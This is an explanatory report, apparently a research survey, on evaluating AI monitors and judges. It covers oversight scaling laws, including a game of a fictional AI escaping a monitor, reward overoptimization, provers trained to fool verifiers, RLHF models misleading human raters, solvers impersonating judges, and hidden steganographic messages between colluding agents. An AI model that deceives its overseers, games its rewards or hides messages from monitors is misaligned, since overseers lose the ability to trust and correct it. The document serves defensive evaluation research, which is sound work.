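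The reverse case, in which the target stays the same and the attacker improves, is more relevant to a stand-in. Against a target that scores 0.80, the same curve gives 27% for an equal attacker, 65% for one at 0.90 and 89% for one at 0.95. A company that keeps an old monitor while everyone else's models improve would face a similar rise. Panfilov and colleagues warn that increasingly capable open models raise the risk to existing systems.

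These forecasts are less precise than they look, because a small difference in score near the top of the exam changes the gap a lot. If the true score of the strongest target in the table were 0.98 instead of 0.99, the human tester's predicted success rate would be 1.2%, four times as high. A few wrong answers in the exam's answer key could shift the score by that much.

Target models may also differ in how easily an equally capable attacker succeeds and in how fast the success rate rises as the attacker's advantage in capability grows. A company would therefore have to test its own model against several attackers of different ability before relying on a curve that relates success rate to that advantage.

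### Ratings for the overseer and the overseen

A single gap treats one point of extra capability in the writer as exactly canceling one point in the reader. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, drop that assumption. They have models play games in which an overseer tries to catch or restrain another AI, and they give each model separate Elo ratings for the two roles. If the overseer's rating is E_G and the other side's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

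p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Each rating depends on the model's general capability g, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Below a level g₁, the model can't really play the game, and its rating stays at a floor. Between g₁ and g₂, the rating rises linearly with slope α. Above g₂, the rating is flat again because more ability no longer helps.

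The plateaus are easiest to see in a counting game. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever says "21" wins. A player who stops on 1, 6, 11 and 16 can't lose. Engels and colleagues had models write programs to play it. The programs' ratings were flat among the weakest models, then rose with capability, and leveled off once models had found the best strategy.

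A forecast depends heavily on the slope and the upper plateau. Suppose a monitor now catches a generator 80% of the time, and the next generator is 400 points higher in general capability. If the slope α is 0, the rate stays at 80%. If α = 0.5, it falls to 56%, and if α = 1, to 29%. But if α = 1 and the generator reaches its upper plateau after the first 100 points, the rate falls only to 69%.

The slopes differed a lot between the four games that the researchers used to study oversight.

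| Game | What the overseer does | How ratings changed with general capability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy among them | Both rose, the overseers' faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side | Judges' rose, debaters' stayed flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer looks for a hidden malicious function | Both rose, the attackers' faster | 10.0% |
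| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping | Monitors' rose, the AI's stayed mostly flat | 9.4% |

The last column applies these trends to a plan for crossing the gap in steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and the plan works only if every step succeeds. The figures use the best number of steps for each game and assume that no rating levels off. Debate does best at 51.7%, only slightly better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing.

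The Backdoor Code result shows why evaluators should check what causes a trend. To win, an attacker had to write a program that passed its ordinary tests, gave a wrong answer on one chosen input, and escaped the reviewer's notice. Stronger models won more often because more of their programs worked, but their working programs were no more likely to deceive the reviewer. A company that saw only the overall trend might wrongly conclude that the code was getting subtler and train its reviewer accordingly.

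The flat trend in Wargames is also hard to interpret. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrated every game and decided whether the AI had escaped. It reused some story elements, such as a scientist named Dr. Anya Sharma, whom the AI tries to manipulate and who appeared in 12% of the transcripts. The models all used roughly similar strategies, which may explain why stronger ones did not escape more often, but the narrator may also have been unable to reward a better plan. Engels and colleagues tried stricter rules for the narrator and got much the same result.

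Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to play Wargames, so the researchers left it out. Such refusals are easy to notice. A model that plays without full effort is a bigger problem for a graded series, because its score will understate its ability. If newer models are both more capable and less inclined to deceive, the trend may flatten even though their ability to deceive is still growing.

### A size advantage that disappears in mixed pairs

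The experiments described so far instructed the writer to persuade, attack or deceive, but agents that work together also influence each other simply by explaining their answers. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) measured this influence in seven open models on three tasks, which were recognizing sarcasm, judging whether a statement is positive or negative, and answering common-sense questions. Two models first answered separately. When they disagreed, one read the other's answer and explanation and decided again. The influence score ranges from 0, if the reader never moved toward the other answer, to 1, if it always switched.

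To study the effect of model size, researchers compared a large and a small model from each of three families, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. The larger models were more persuasive on average, but most of this advantage came from pairs in which a model read an explanation by another copy of itself. In pairs of different sizes, the larger models had no general advantage. The small Gemma and Llama models were about as influential as the large ones, or more so, while the small Qwen model had little success persuading the large one.

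If the target is not fixed and each model reads its own work, the reader changes with the writer, so an apparent effect of a stronger writer may come from the change in reader. The texts also change, because a model can disagree with itself only on texts where its answers vary between attempts. For most of these models, those were a small minority of the texts.

The reading model mattered more than the writing model throughout. Average susceptibility had a standard deviation of 0.19 across models and tasks, compared with 0.10 for persuasiveness. Small changes to the prompt could matter more than either. Llama 70B's influence score over Qwen 72B was 0.13 when the prompt included Qwen's own earlier answer and 0.76 when it did not. Evaluators therefore need to keep the whole exchange the same across the series of generators, and a trend measured with one prompt may not hold with another.

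The study is weaker evidence about future AI than about mixed teams of today's models. It used compressed versions of open models, single exchanges and questions with two possible answers. It also tested only two sizes per family, which is too few to show the shape of a trend. Size is a crude measure of a generator's strength, because one of the most persuasive models on the sarcasm task was OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, which is much smaller than Llama 70B. When the researchers swapped the two models' explanations, so that each model saw its own explanation presented as the other's, both still gave more weight to the one from GPT-OSS.

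### Choosing the capability axis

The GPT-OSS result raises the question of what should go on the horizontal axis. Compute is useful because developers know it before they train a model, but it misses nearly everything that happens afterwards, as the two versions of GPT-4o showed. Release date is even easier to find, but it puts a small laptop model next to a frontier model released the same day.

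An exam score such as MMLU-Pro includes the effects of post-training, but it measures knowledge and reasoning rather than skill at influencing a reader, and it stops being useful when models approach full marks. Elo ratings have no upper limit, but on Chatbot Arena they depend on what voters like, and Engels and colleagues suspect this is why some weaker models did not fit their curve. Panfilov and colleagues found that attack success was strongly related to scores on the social science parts of MMLU-Pro, so a narrower measure might work better than a general one. However, they used one exam and a limited set of models, so the relationship might be a coincidence of how those models were trained.

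Evaluators should not rank the generators by how well they mislead the target. That ranking would almost guarantee that the curve fits, and nobody would know where to place a model that doesn't exist yet.

Forecasters also need to predict how capable the next generators will be. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compares one-step forecasts, which predict a benchmark score directly from compute or release date, with two-step forecasts. A two-step forecast first predicts a general measure of capability, such as an Elo rating or a single score summarizing several benchmarks, and then uses it to predict the benchmark score. The second step can use much better information about what a model can do, but the forecast includes the errors of both steps. If compute might grow anywhere between tenfold and a hundredfold, the forecast ranges from 1.6 to 3.2 points even if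 Hackenburg's slope is exact.

For safety, the average generator at a given size may matter less than the best one. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fits a curve to the upper edge of models' scores at each level of compute, rather than their average, and checks a fit from earlier models against later ones. Evaluators could fit the same kind of curve to a target's failure rate. The upper edge would follow the March version of GPT-4o, so the measurement would include the gap between the two versions. However, the method needs many models because only a few lie near the edge.

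A series assembled from separate published experiments can show a trend that comes from differences between the studies rather than between the models. Hölbling and colleagues found that, after adjusting for other differences, conversations were more persuasive than single messages, and health topics produced larger effects than political ones. If newer models happened to be tested in conversations about health, the series would show a rise even if all the models were equally persuasive.

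### Ceilings and breaks

No rate can exceed 100%, and it may level off below that. A few points can fit curves that level off at very different rates. The invented figures below show how often a reviewer approves faulty code from four generators, along with two logistic curves.

| Generator level | Measured | Curve with a ceiling of 100% | Curve with a ceiling of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
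| 2 | 9% | 8.8% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 15% | 15.0% | 15.5% |
| 4 | 24% | 24.3% | 23.8% |
| 5 | | 37% | 32% |
| 8 | | 78% | 47% |

With 400 faulty changes per generator, chance alone would typically move each measurement by one or two percentage points, so the data can't distinguish between the curves. The forecasts differ by five points at the next level and by 31 points at level 8. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) similarly notes that data alone usually can't rule out either of two curve shapes for general AI progress. Forecasters also need a reason to expect a particular ceiling.

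There are some reasons to expect a ceiling on persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues mention theories that people can be persuaded only so far, and doubt that many would choose to have long, detailed political discussions outside a paid survey. Suttle and Lillis's review of earlier research reports that larger models are more persuasive, but that this advantage may level off. A ceiling is harder to justify for code review, because a reviewer that can't follow a program at all might approve every fault in it.

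People also predict too readily that a trend will level off. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) gives the example of United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates. The projections repeatedly showed the decline about to slow, but the rates kept falling at the same pace. An evaluator who assumes that a target's failure rate will soon level off needs better evidence than the feeling that it can't keep rising.

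Scores can also rise faster than a trend predicts when developers change how they build models. Apollo Research predicted that by the beginning of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repair tasks. Its method left out recent gains from letting models compute for longer before answering, and some of the researchers thought the estimates were too conservative for that reason. The older models in the data did not work this way, so their scores gave little indication of how much it would help.

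A gradual break in a trend can in principle be predicted from earlier points, but only with a very large number of repeated training runs, according to Ethan Caballero, who co-wrote *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, a paper that fits curves with several bends. A sufficiently sharp break can't be predicted at all. Evaluators who test commercial models would struggle to predict even gradual breaks, because they have one copy of each model and can't retrain it to see how much its results vary by chance.

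### New kinds of content behind a smooth curve

Suppose five coding models get faults past a reviewer 5%, 7%, 9%, 11% and 13% of the time. Extending the trend gives a forecast of 15% for the next model, and the same method would have predicted the fifth model's rate exactly from the first four. But suppose that in 10% of its faulty changes, the next model hides the fault in a kind of program that none of the others could write, and the reviewer misses 80% of those and 15% of the rest. The real rate is then 0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 80%, or 21.5%.

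The first five measurements contained no programs of the new kind, so neither a closer fit nor more tests of the same five models could have shown this. In the coverage formula, the uncovered share u was zero for all five generators and 10% for the next one.

A smooth rise can come from more of the same kind of content, from a gradual change in method, or from both, and the failure rate alone doesn't distinguish them. The most persuasive models in Hackenburg's experiments, for example, won people over mostly by giving them more facts, a method already familiar to human campaigners.

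Evaluators can find out more by sorting the failures into kinds and tracking each kind separately across models. If one kind accounts for 0.5% of the failures from the third model, 1% from the fourth and 2% from the fifth, its share has doubled twice while hardly affecting the total. At that rate it would reach 16% three models later. Tracking such a rare kind takes a lot of data, since 400 failures would contain only about two examples at 0.5%. Someone must also recognize that those two examples belong together and differ from the rest, which will be harder if they use an idea the evaluators have never seen.

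## Outputs optimized to fool automated judges

No graded series contains a generator stronger than the best existing model, but evaluators can make up for the missing capability with search, by optimizing an ordinary generator's output against a judge. If a reviewing model gives high scores to any function with a confident comment, a future AI might exploit this by writing such a comment on its first try. A weaker model probably wouldn't, but if training rewards it every time the reviewer's score rises, it may arrive at the same comment after 100,000 attempts.

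This works only if the modest model sometimes produces a weak form of the trick by accident, because training can't reinforce behavior that never occurs. The tricks found through search must also resemble the ones a more capable AI would choose, which is much harder to establish.

### How score and quality come apart

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a generator can raise a judge's score before real quality suffers. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. Its score, the *gold reward*, represented the quality that developers want. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. A smaller model's score was the *proxy reward*. When they optimized GPT-3 models against a proxy, the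 proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell, a decline called *reward overoptimization*.

To compare different amounts of optimization, they measured how far each generator had moved from its starting point, using a quantity called the *KL divergence*. For best-of-n sampling it has a simple formula. Rank the generator's ordinary outputs by proxy score on a scale u from 0 to 1. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale, but the best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the winners:

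KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 64, this is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Keeping only the top 1 in 24 of all outputs would move the generator just as far. A thousand drafts give 5.9 nats and 60,000 give 10, so each additional nat requires about 2.7 times as many drafts.

With d = √KL, the gold reward followed one curve for each method:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

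reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain over the starting model, and the constants α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that d, where the divergence is four times as large. If the best results came at 64 drafts, the gain would vanish at a divergence of 12.7 nats, or about 900,000 drafts. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

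Under reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence at which it peaks. This does not make reinforcement learning safer, because it uses far more divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same improvement. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers compared them at equal proxy scores.

The proxy can differ from the gold reward in two ways. The first is random noise. If this noise is normally distributed and independent of the gold reward, selection favors outputs whose proxy scores were partly lucky. When noise and real quality vary equally, half of the apparent gain is real, and quality never falls. The second is error on outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data, and quality usually falls only when this kind is present. For example, a proxy trained on data where longer answers were better may keep rewarding length after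 it stops helping. Evaluators who want stand-ins for manipulative content need outputs with the second kind of error, because outputs that were only lucky may still be good.

A result from Gao and colleagues gives limited support for using search in place of capability. They optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter generator and a 6-billion-parameter one against the same proxy. The larger generator wrote better answers from the start and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was nearly the same. The amount of optimization therefore mattered more than the generator's size. Two sizes are too few to show a trend, and neither model was capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may break down once models can do this.

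### What later work changed

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train a model directly on people's preferences, without first training a separate reward model to score outputs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning fits these methods too, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem.

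Gao and colleagues had found that more training data for the proxy helped, but could not describe the relationship cleanly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit that includes it:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data, σ is the spread of real quality among ordinary outputs, and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. At 3.2 nats, even with a perfect judge, optimization could raise average quality by at most about 2.5σ. Once K exceeds the term containing M, the proxy's training data limit the gain, and further optimization cannot raise that limit.

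To test the effect of the amount of data, the researchers trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and selected among up to 8,192 responses. The best gain grew roughly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, so doubling the gain would take about M⁴ comparisons, for instance a trillion instead of a thousand. This formula fitted well, but for the smallest proxy ln M fitted almost equally well. The researchers also imitated reinforcement learning by reweighting a fixed pool of responses, so they did not test whether training would discover outputs outside that pool.

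Developers would use this result to decide when to stop optimizing. Evaluators looking for a judge's errors have a reason to continue past that point, because any further rise in the score must come from something other than real quality.

### Provers trained to be convincing and wrong

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, directly rewarded wrong outputs, which maximizing a score produces only as a side effect. A *prover* solved grade-school mathematics problems, and a *verifier* scored how likely each solution was to be correct. In the main runs, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. The prover earned a high reward for solutions that the verifier accepted, provided they were correct when it played a helpful role and incorrect when it played a sneaky one. The researchers then trained a new verifier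 on a mixture that included the latest prover's solutions, and repeated the process with a fresh prover.

In each round, the sneaky prover eventually wrote wrong solutions that scored as high as correct ones, but this took longer in later rounds. The researchers also trained separate provers purely to attack the verifiers. From the second round onwards, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood these attacks for as long as the researchers ran them, while those with a thousandth remained exploitable for several more rounds.

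Early sneaky solutions contained several obvious mistakes. Later ones were mostly sound but had a single flaw, such as a sentence translated into the wrong equation. GPT-4 rated the solutions piece by piece. Their average rating rose over the rounds, but their worst piece still scored very low, so GPT-4 could still find the flaws, which were hard to spot mainly for a much smaller verifier.

Human contractors under a time limit also caught fewer sneaky solutions as the rounds went on, though they still labeled a fairly high share correctly. This suggests tricks learned against a small model can transfer to people. The evidence is weak, however, because Kirchner and colleagues describe the human study as a pilot with design flaws.

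The choice of reward affected how useful the outputs were as a test. Training went less well when the reward put being wrong ahead of being convincing. The researchers suspect that helpful and sneaky solutions developed different styles, which would let a verifier tell them apart without checking the mathematics. Test inputs with such a difference in style would make a judge seem more accurate than it is. In another version, the prover was not assigned a helpful or sneaky role and was rewarded only with the verifier's score. People's accuracy on its solutions did not change significantly across rounds, though this pilot also had design flaws.

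A prover trained only to get correct answers also became hard to check. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became unintelligible.

### Training that misled human evaluators

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a generator against a reward model that predicts people's ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether RLHF teaches models to mislead people even if nobody intends it to. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. For the story questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar answers and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

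Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, with the story available, or ten minutes to judge each program using their own tests.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after training | People's overall error rate, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 41.0%, then 65.1% | 42.9%, then 58.5% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7%, then 70.2% | 40.8%, then 48.2% |
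| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6%, then 47.9% | 31.3%, then 45.7% |

The models hardly improved at the tasks. The trained story model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its made-up evidence was more convincing. The trained programming model's code was harder to read. One of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the official tests, compared with 58% for the original model's attempt. Training had not included the evaluators' tests, so what the model learned from a crude score also worked on people.

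In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examine the code and argue that the story experiment left the model little to learn except persuasion. The software cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text, and the reward models were not given the stories. They reran the version with the general reward model, using full stories, a newer generator and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the conflict between score and accuracy disappeared. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as the score rose. The original pattern therefore seems to have depended on the choice of model or other details as well as on the missing text.

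Wen's team told the critics that the limited information was deliberate, meant to imitate realistic human evaluation, but the original paper does not mention this. In the programming task, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code.

The critics did not repeat the human study. Its error rates are still evidence that outputs optimized against a judge that cannot check the facts can also mislead hurried people, but much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such outputs. Evidence that these outputs can mislead people is enough for a stand-in, because evaluators may use any training method that produces a demanding test.

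Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activations. It worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on the RLHF model. Evaluators who test a detector only on deliberate deception may therefore overestimate how well it will find errors that training introduced unintentionally.

### Searching for disagreement between reward models

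Answer keys make it easy to reward wrong solutions in mathematics, but most writing has none. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses a second reward model instead. Its method, Adv-RM, trains a generator to raise one reward model's score while lowering the other's. When the two scores for a response differ greatly, the response is probably unlike the models' training data, and at least one score must be badly wrong.

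The researchers tested this assumption with a gold reward model. Disagreement was almost uncorrelated with quality for ordinary responses (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 for the generator's responses, where disagreement was much greater. Disagreement is therefore useful for finding extreme failures but not for ranking ordinary responses.

Adv-RM then found failures in three leading reward models, where the model scored a generated response above an ordinary one of higher quality. Human annotators confirmed 100%, 83% and 79% of the sampled cases. Training longer than usual against the reward model's score produced confirmed failures in only 18% to 24% of cases, and many of those outputs were good answers with minor quirks. Even heavy optimization can therefore be a weak test if nothing directs the search toward bad outputs.

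Depending on the reward model, a high-scoring response might repeat the question, contain gibberish in the middle of a long text, or lack punctuation.

Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 such responses to a reward model's training data as examples of bad answers. After two rounds, Adv-RM no longer found failures. Developers could train against the hardened model for up to three times as long before the outputs got worse, although the procedure took about three times the computing power. Adding many more examples made the results worse, perhaps because the examples were too alike. The hardened model had become resistant to one kind of search, which might have covered only a small part of its errors.

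### What trained critics learned to do

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses an AI model's verdicts to reward a generator. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a solver on difficult mathematics problems with a weaker, fixed judge. Without an opponent, the solver's reward rose while its accuracy fell. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through, nearly all did. The solver also declared problems flawed and used authoritative language. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

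The researchers then trained a critic to argue against each solution before the judge decided. Earlier debate experiments had mostly used untrained debaters, but here one model learned to be both solver and critic through reinforcement learning. The judge voted eight times, and if a share r of the votes accepted the solution, the solver's reward was r and the critic's was 1 − r, before penalties for things such as length.

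Debate kept the judge's verdicts closer to the truth for longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge. The stability matters more in practice than the modest gain in peak accuracy, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

The critic learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped, but also to object to harmless ambiguities in the question. It often conceded early in training but rarely did later, even when it was instructed to confirm correct solutions. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle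 errors.

With the weakened judge, letting the solver reply raised accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge. However, the solver began using capital letters and making accusations against the critic. In a separate experiment, the researchers used answer keys to reward the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, but progress was slow. The same model could learn to classify solutions correctly, so the difficulty was in convincing the judge.

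A trained critic is a useful stand-in because it can show that a judge rejects good work. Most other stand-ins test only whether a judge accepts bad work. A future AI might want either result, for example if it reviewed a competitor's code.

### Gibberish and plausible mistakes

The outputs from these experiments range from nonsense to errors that a hurried person would miss.

| Study | What earned a reward | Typical output | Effect on people |
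|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | A wrong solution that the verifier accepts | Sound mathematics with one flaw | Caught fewer over time, in a flawed pilot |
| Wen and colleagues | A high score from a reward model, or passing two easy tests | Consistent arguments with invented evidence; code that passes simple tests | Approved 18 to 24 percentage points more wrong outputs |
| Bukharin and colleagues | A high score from one reward model and a low one from another | Repetition, gibberish or missing punctuation | Usually recognized the worse response |
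| Kenton and colleagues (2026) | A verdict for the solver or for the critic | Impersonation of the judge; nitpicking and bluffs | Not tested |

A gibberish response that gets a high score shows that a reward model is unsafe to train against, because training may eventually find the same error. It is weak evidence of how a capable AI would persuade anyone, since such an AI would usually have to satisfy several readers, including users who would notice gibberish immediately. Sneaky solutions and misleading programs are better previews of manipulation because they have to look right, but selecting outputs by score is enough to produce them, even if the model doesn't understand its reader.

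Evaluators can steer the search toward plausible errors by discarding any output that a second reader easily recognizes as bad. But a very strict filter might also remove unfamiliar tricks that the second reader rejects for the wrong reason.

None of these experiments directly tested whether a modest model optimized against a judge finds the same errors in that judge as a more capable model without optimization. To test this, researchers could train a modest model against a judge, classify the tricks that worked, and check whether a much stronger model uses the same kinds of tricks when simply asked to persuade that judge. If the stronger model mostly used other kinds, optimization would be a poor substitute for capability, no matter how often the optimized model's outputs fooled the judge.

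### When the judge also does the counting

When outputs are optimized against a judge, that judge's count of successes becomes unreliable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows this for judges that decide whether a model has given a harmful answer. The researchers used five methods to provoke such answers from four open models. People then labeled more than 6,400 of the outputs that one judge had flagged as harmful, and considered only about 22% of them harmful.

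Four other judges also did little better than guessing on a balanced selection of the flagged outputs. This result doesn't measure their general accuracy, because the first judge had already removed most of the easy cases, such as plain refusals. Evaluators who optimize against a judge select outputs in a similar way when they keep only the ones it scores highest.

Repeated attempts can make a method look successful even if it never works. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a model that always behaved well would appear to fail on 63% of requests after 100 independent attempts at each. In one comparison in the audit, a method that relied on many attempts had the highest success rate according to the judge and the lowest after correction. People also did not consistently rate outputs as more harmful after more optimization.

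The correction multiplies the reported success rate by the judge's *precision*, the share of flagged outputs that are really harmful. Suppose method A has a reported success rate of 90% and a precision of 20%, while method B has 50% and 60%. The corrected rates are 18% and 30%, so the ranking reverses. The corrected rate is too low when a method produces several flagged outputs for the same request. If five flagged outputs each have an independent 20% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 67%.

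The same caution applies when evaluators optimize faulty code against a reviewing model. Optimization may remove the fault, in which case the reviewer would be right to approve the code. Evaluators therefore need to confirm, independently of the reviewer, that the approved code is still faulty.

### Errors that many judges share

An error found in one judge may disappear when its developer retrains it. Different judges will score future AI's outputs, and developers will train it against different reward models. An error that many judges share, however, probably has a common cause, such as human raters who favor long or confident answers, so later judges may well have it too, and future AI may learn to exploit it.

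Suppose evaluators optimize outputs against one judge and then show them to ten others. If eight of the ten make the same error, Laplace's rule of succession, (k + 1)/(n + 2) for k errors among n judges, gives a 75% chance that the next comparable judge will make it too. If none do, the chance is about 8%. The count excludes the judge used for optimization because the outputs were selected to fool it. The rule assumes that the next judge is like the ten. If all ten were built on one base model, they may be little better evidence than a single judge.

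*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that automated judges often erred on the same outputs. Three of its judges were right on 51% to 59% of outputs overall, but on only 17% to 30% of those that all the other judges got wrong. If the errors had been independent, their accuracy would have stayed about the same. Voting among such judges therefore improves accuracy little, and their agreement can give evaluators false confidence.

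In Adv-RM, by contrast, responses that fooled one reward model transferred only weakly in one case and not at all between the two Nemotron models. But the method searches for responses on which reward models disagree, so it tends to avoid errors they share. For two of the three reward models, the generator even earned its reward by lowering the third model's score. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss a bad response if all the reward models score it highly.

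When Llama 405B checked the failures in place of people, it confirmed 99% and 82% for two of the reward models. For the one built on a Llama model, it confirmed only 24%, while people had confirmed 83%. Models from the same family may make the same mistakes, although the study did not test this explanation.

An output that fools one judge can also fool others without manipulation, because the solution is ambiguous or exceptionally hard to check. To test for this, evaluators can give the same judges the original, unoptimized version of the faulty work. If most judges reject that version but accept the optimized one, the optimization exploits a weakness they share.

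Errors peculiar to one judge still matter if that judge will stay in use. A company that guards its software with an old monitor needs protection from that monitor's weaknesses, whether or not other monitors share them. A future AI could also search for the peculiar errors of whatever judge it faces. Against that threat, evaluators may learn less from the particular trick than from how much search it took to find. Kirchner and colleagues measured this by counting the training steps needed to defeat each verifier.

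## Hidden messages planted to test monitors

When an output is optimized against a judge, the judge can read all the text that it misjudges. Future AI systems might also send each other hidden messages that a monitor reads without noticing. For example, two coding agents could use ordinary-looking review comments to agree not to report each other's mistakes. Nobody can collect such messages yet, and looking for them in today's traffic is little help. If a monitor finds nothing in a million real messages, we can't tell whether there was nothing to find or it missed every hidden message.

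Evaluators therefore plant messages themselves. They know which texts contain one, so they can count the monitor's misses.

### Hiding a message and making it unreadable

*Steganography* hides the fact that a message exists, while *encoding* only makes the message unreadable to outsiders. In 1983, the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described the problem of hiding a message with a story about two prisoners. They are in separate cells and want to plan an escape, but the warden's agents carry their letters. The warden delivers only letters that he can read and that look harmless. He would stop a letter in cipher, so the prisoners need one that seems to be about something else.

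A hidden message tests whether the monitor, like a warden checking prisoners' letters, can detect that a message is there at all. This differs from an encoded message, which tests whether the monitor recognizes that it can't read something.

In 1998, Christian Cachin proposed a criterion for how well a message is hidden. Hidden text is undetectable to the extent that its distribution matches that of ordinary text. If the two distributions are identical, no statistical test can reliably find the message, as *Perfectly Secure Steganography* (2008) notes. If they differ slightly, the KL divergence D between ordinary and message-carrying text limits what a monitor can achieve. For a monitor that catches a share d of hidden messages and wrongly flags a share f of ordinary texts,

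f · ln(f/d) + (1 − f) · ln((1 − f)/(1 − d)) ≤ D

Suppose D is 0.05 nats and the monitor may flag 1% of ordinary texts. It can catch at most about 8% of the hidden messages, however capable it is. But divergence adds up over independent messages. If the same two agents exchange 100 of them, D for the whole correspondence is 5 nats, and the limit rises above 99%. A monitor that reads each message separately doesn't benefit from this increase.

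Applying the criterion requires knowing what ordinary text looks like. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, point out that this is circular for an AI's written reasoning, because collecting examples without hidden messages requires already knowing which ones have none. Ordinary reasoning also varies a lot between models. Researchers often instead ask another model whether a text looks suspicious, but hidden content can look normal, and odd text can be a harmless result of training. For instance, OpenAI's o3 has produced reasoning with strange word choices, and it is unclear whether they meant anything.

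A planted test avoids the circularity because the evaluators also produce the clean samples. However, those samples only show how today's generator normally writes. A new model may write differently enough to trigger the monitor even when its text contains no hidden message.

### How evaluators run the test

Evaluators have one model write two sets of texts on the same subjects, one with hidden messages and one without. If the sets also differ in length or style, the monitor may detect that difference instead of the messages. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026) distinguishes detecting hidden messages from detecting AI-written text, since texts with and without them may come from the same model.

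The monitor usually gives each text a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The *detection rate* is the share of planted messages it flags, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of clean texts it flags. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) treats false alarms and missed detections as separate risks. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, so evaluators should choose the threshold before the final test and report both rates at that threshold. *STEGOGUARD-LM* also calls for separate results for each way of hiding a message. A monitor could average a 90% detection rate across ten methods while missing every message hidden by one of them.

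Evaluators also have to check that the intended reader can recover the message. If that reader can't, the text didn't communicate anything, and the monitor didn't fail by ignoring it.

Anwar and colleagues turned this check into a measure. They compare a *receiver*, which knows the code, with a *sentinel*, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. Both attempt a task with and without the text. If the text improves the receiver's accuracy by I_rec and the sentinel's by I_sen, then

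normalized steganographic gap = 1 − I_sen / I_rec

If a text raises the receiver's accuracy by 40 percentage points and the sentinel's by 10, the gap is 0.75, so three quarters of the benefit went only to the receiver, which has the code.

To test the measure, the researchers trained models to track a series of coin flips using code words. The gap was 0.92 for a sentinel that had learned none of the code words and 0.29 for one that had learned half of them. In a different pair of models, the sentinel also lacked just two code words, but the gap was 0.70, so the number of unknown words did not reliably predict the difficulty. Giving a sentinel more time to reason helped it work out the code and narrowed the gap.

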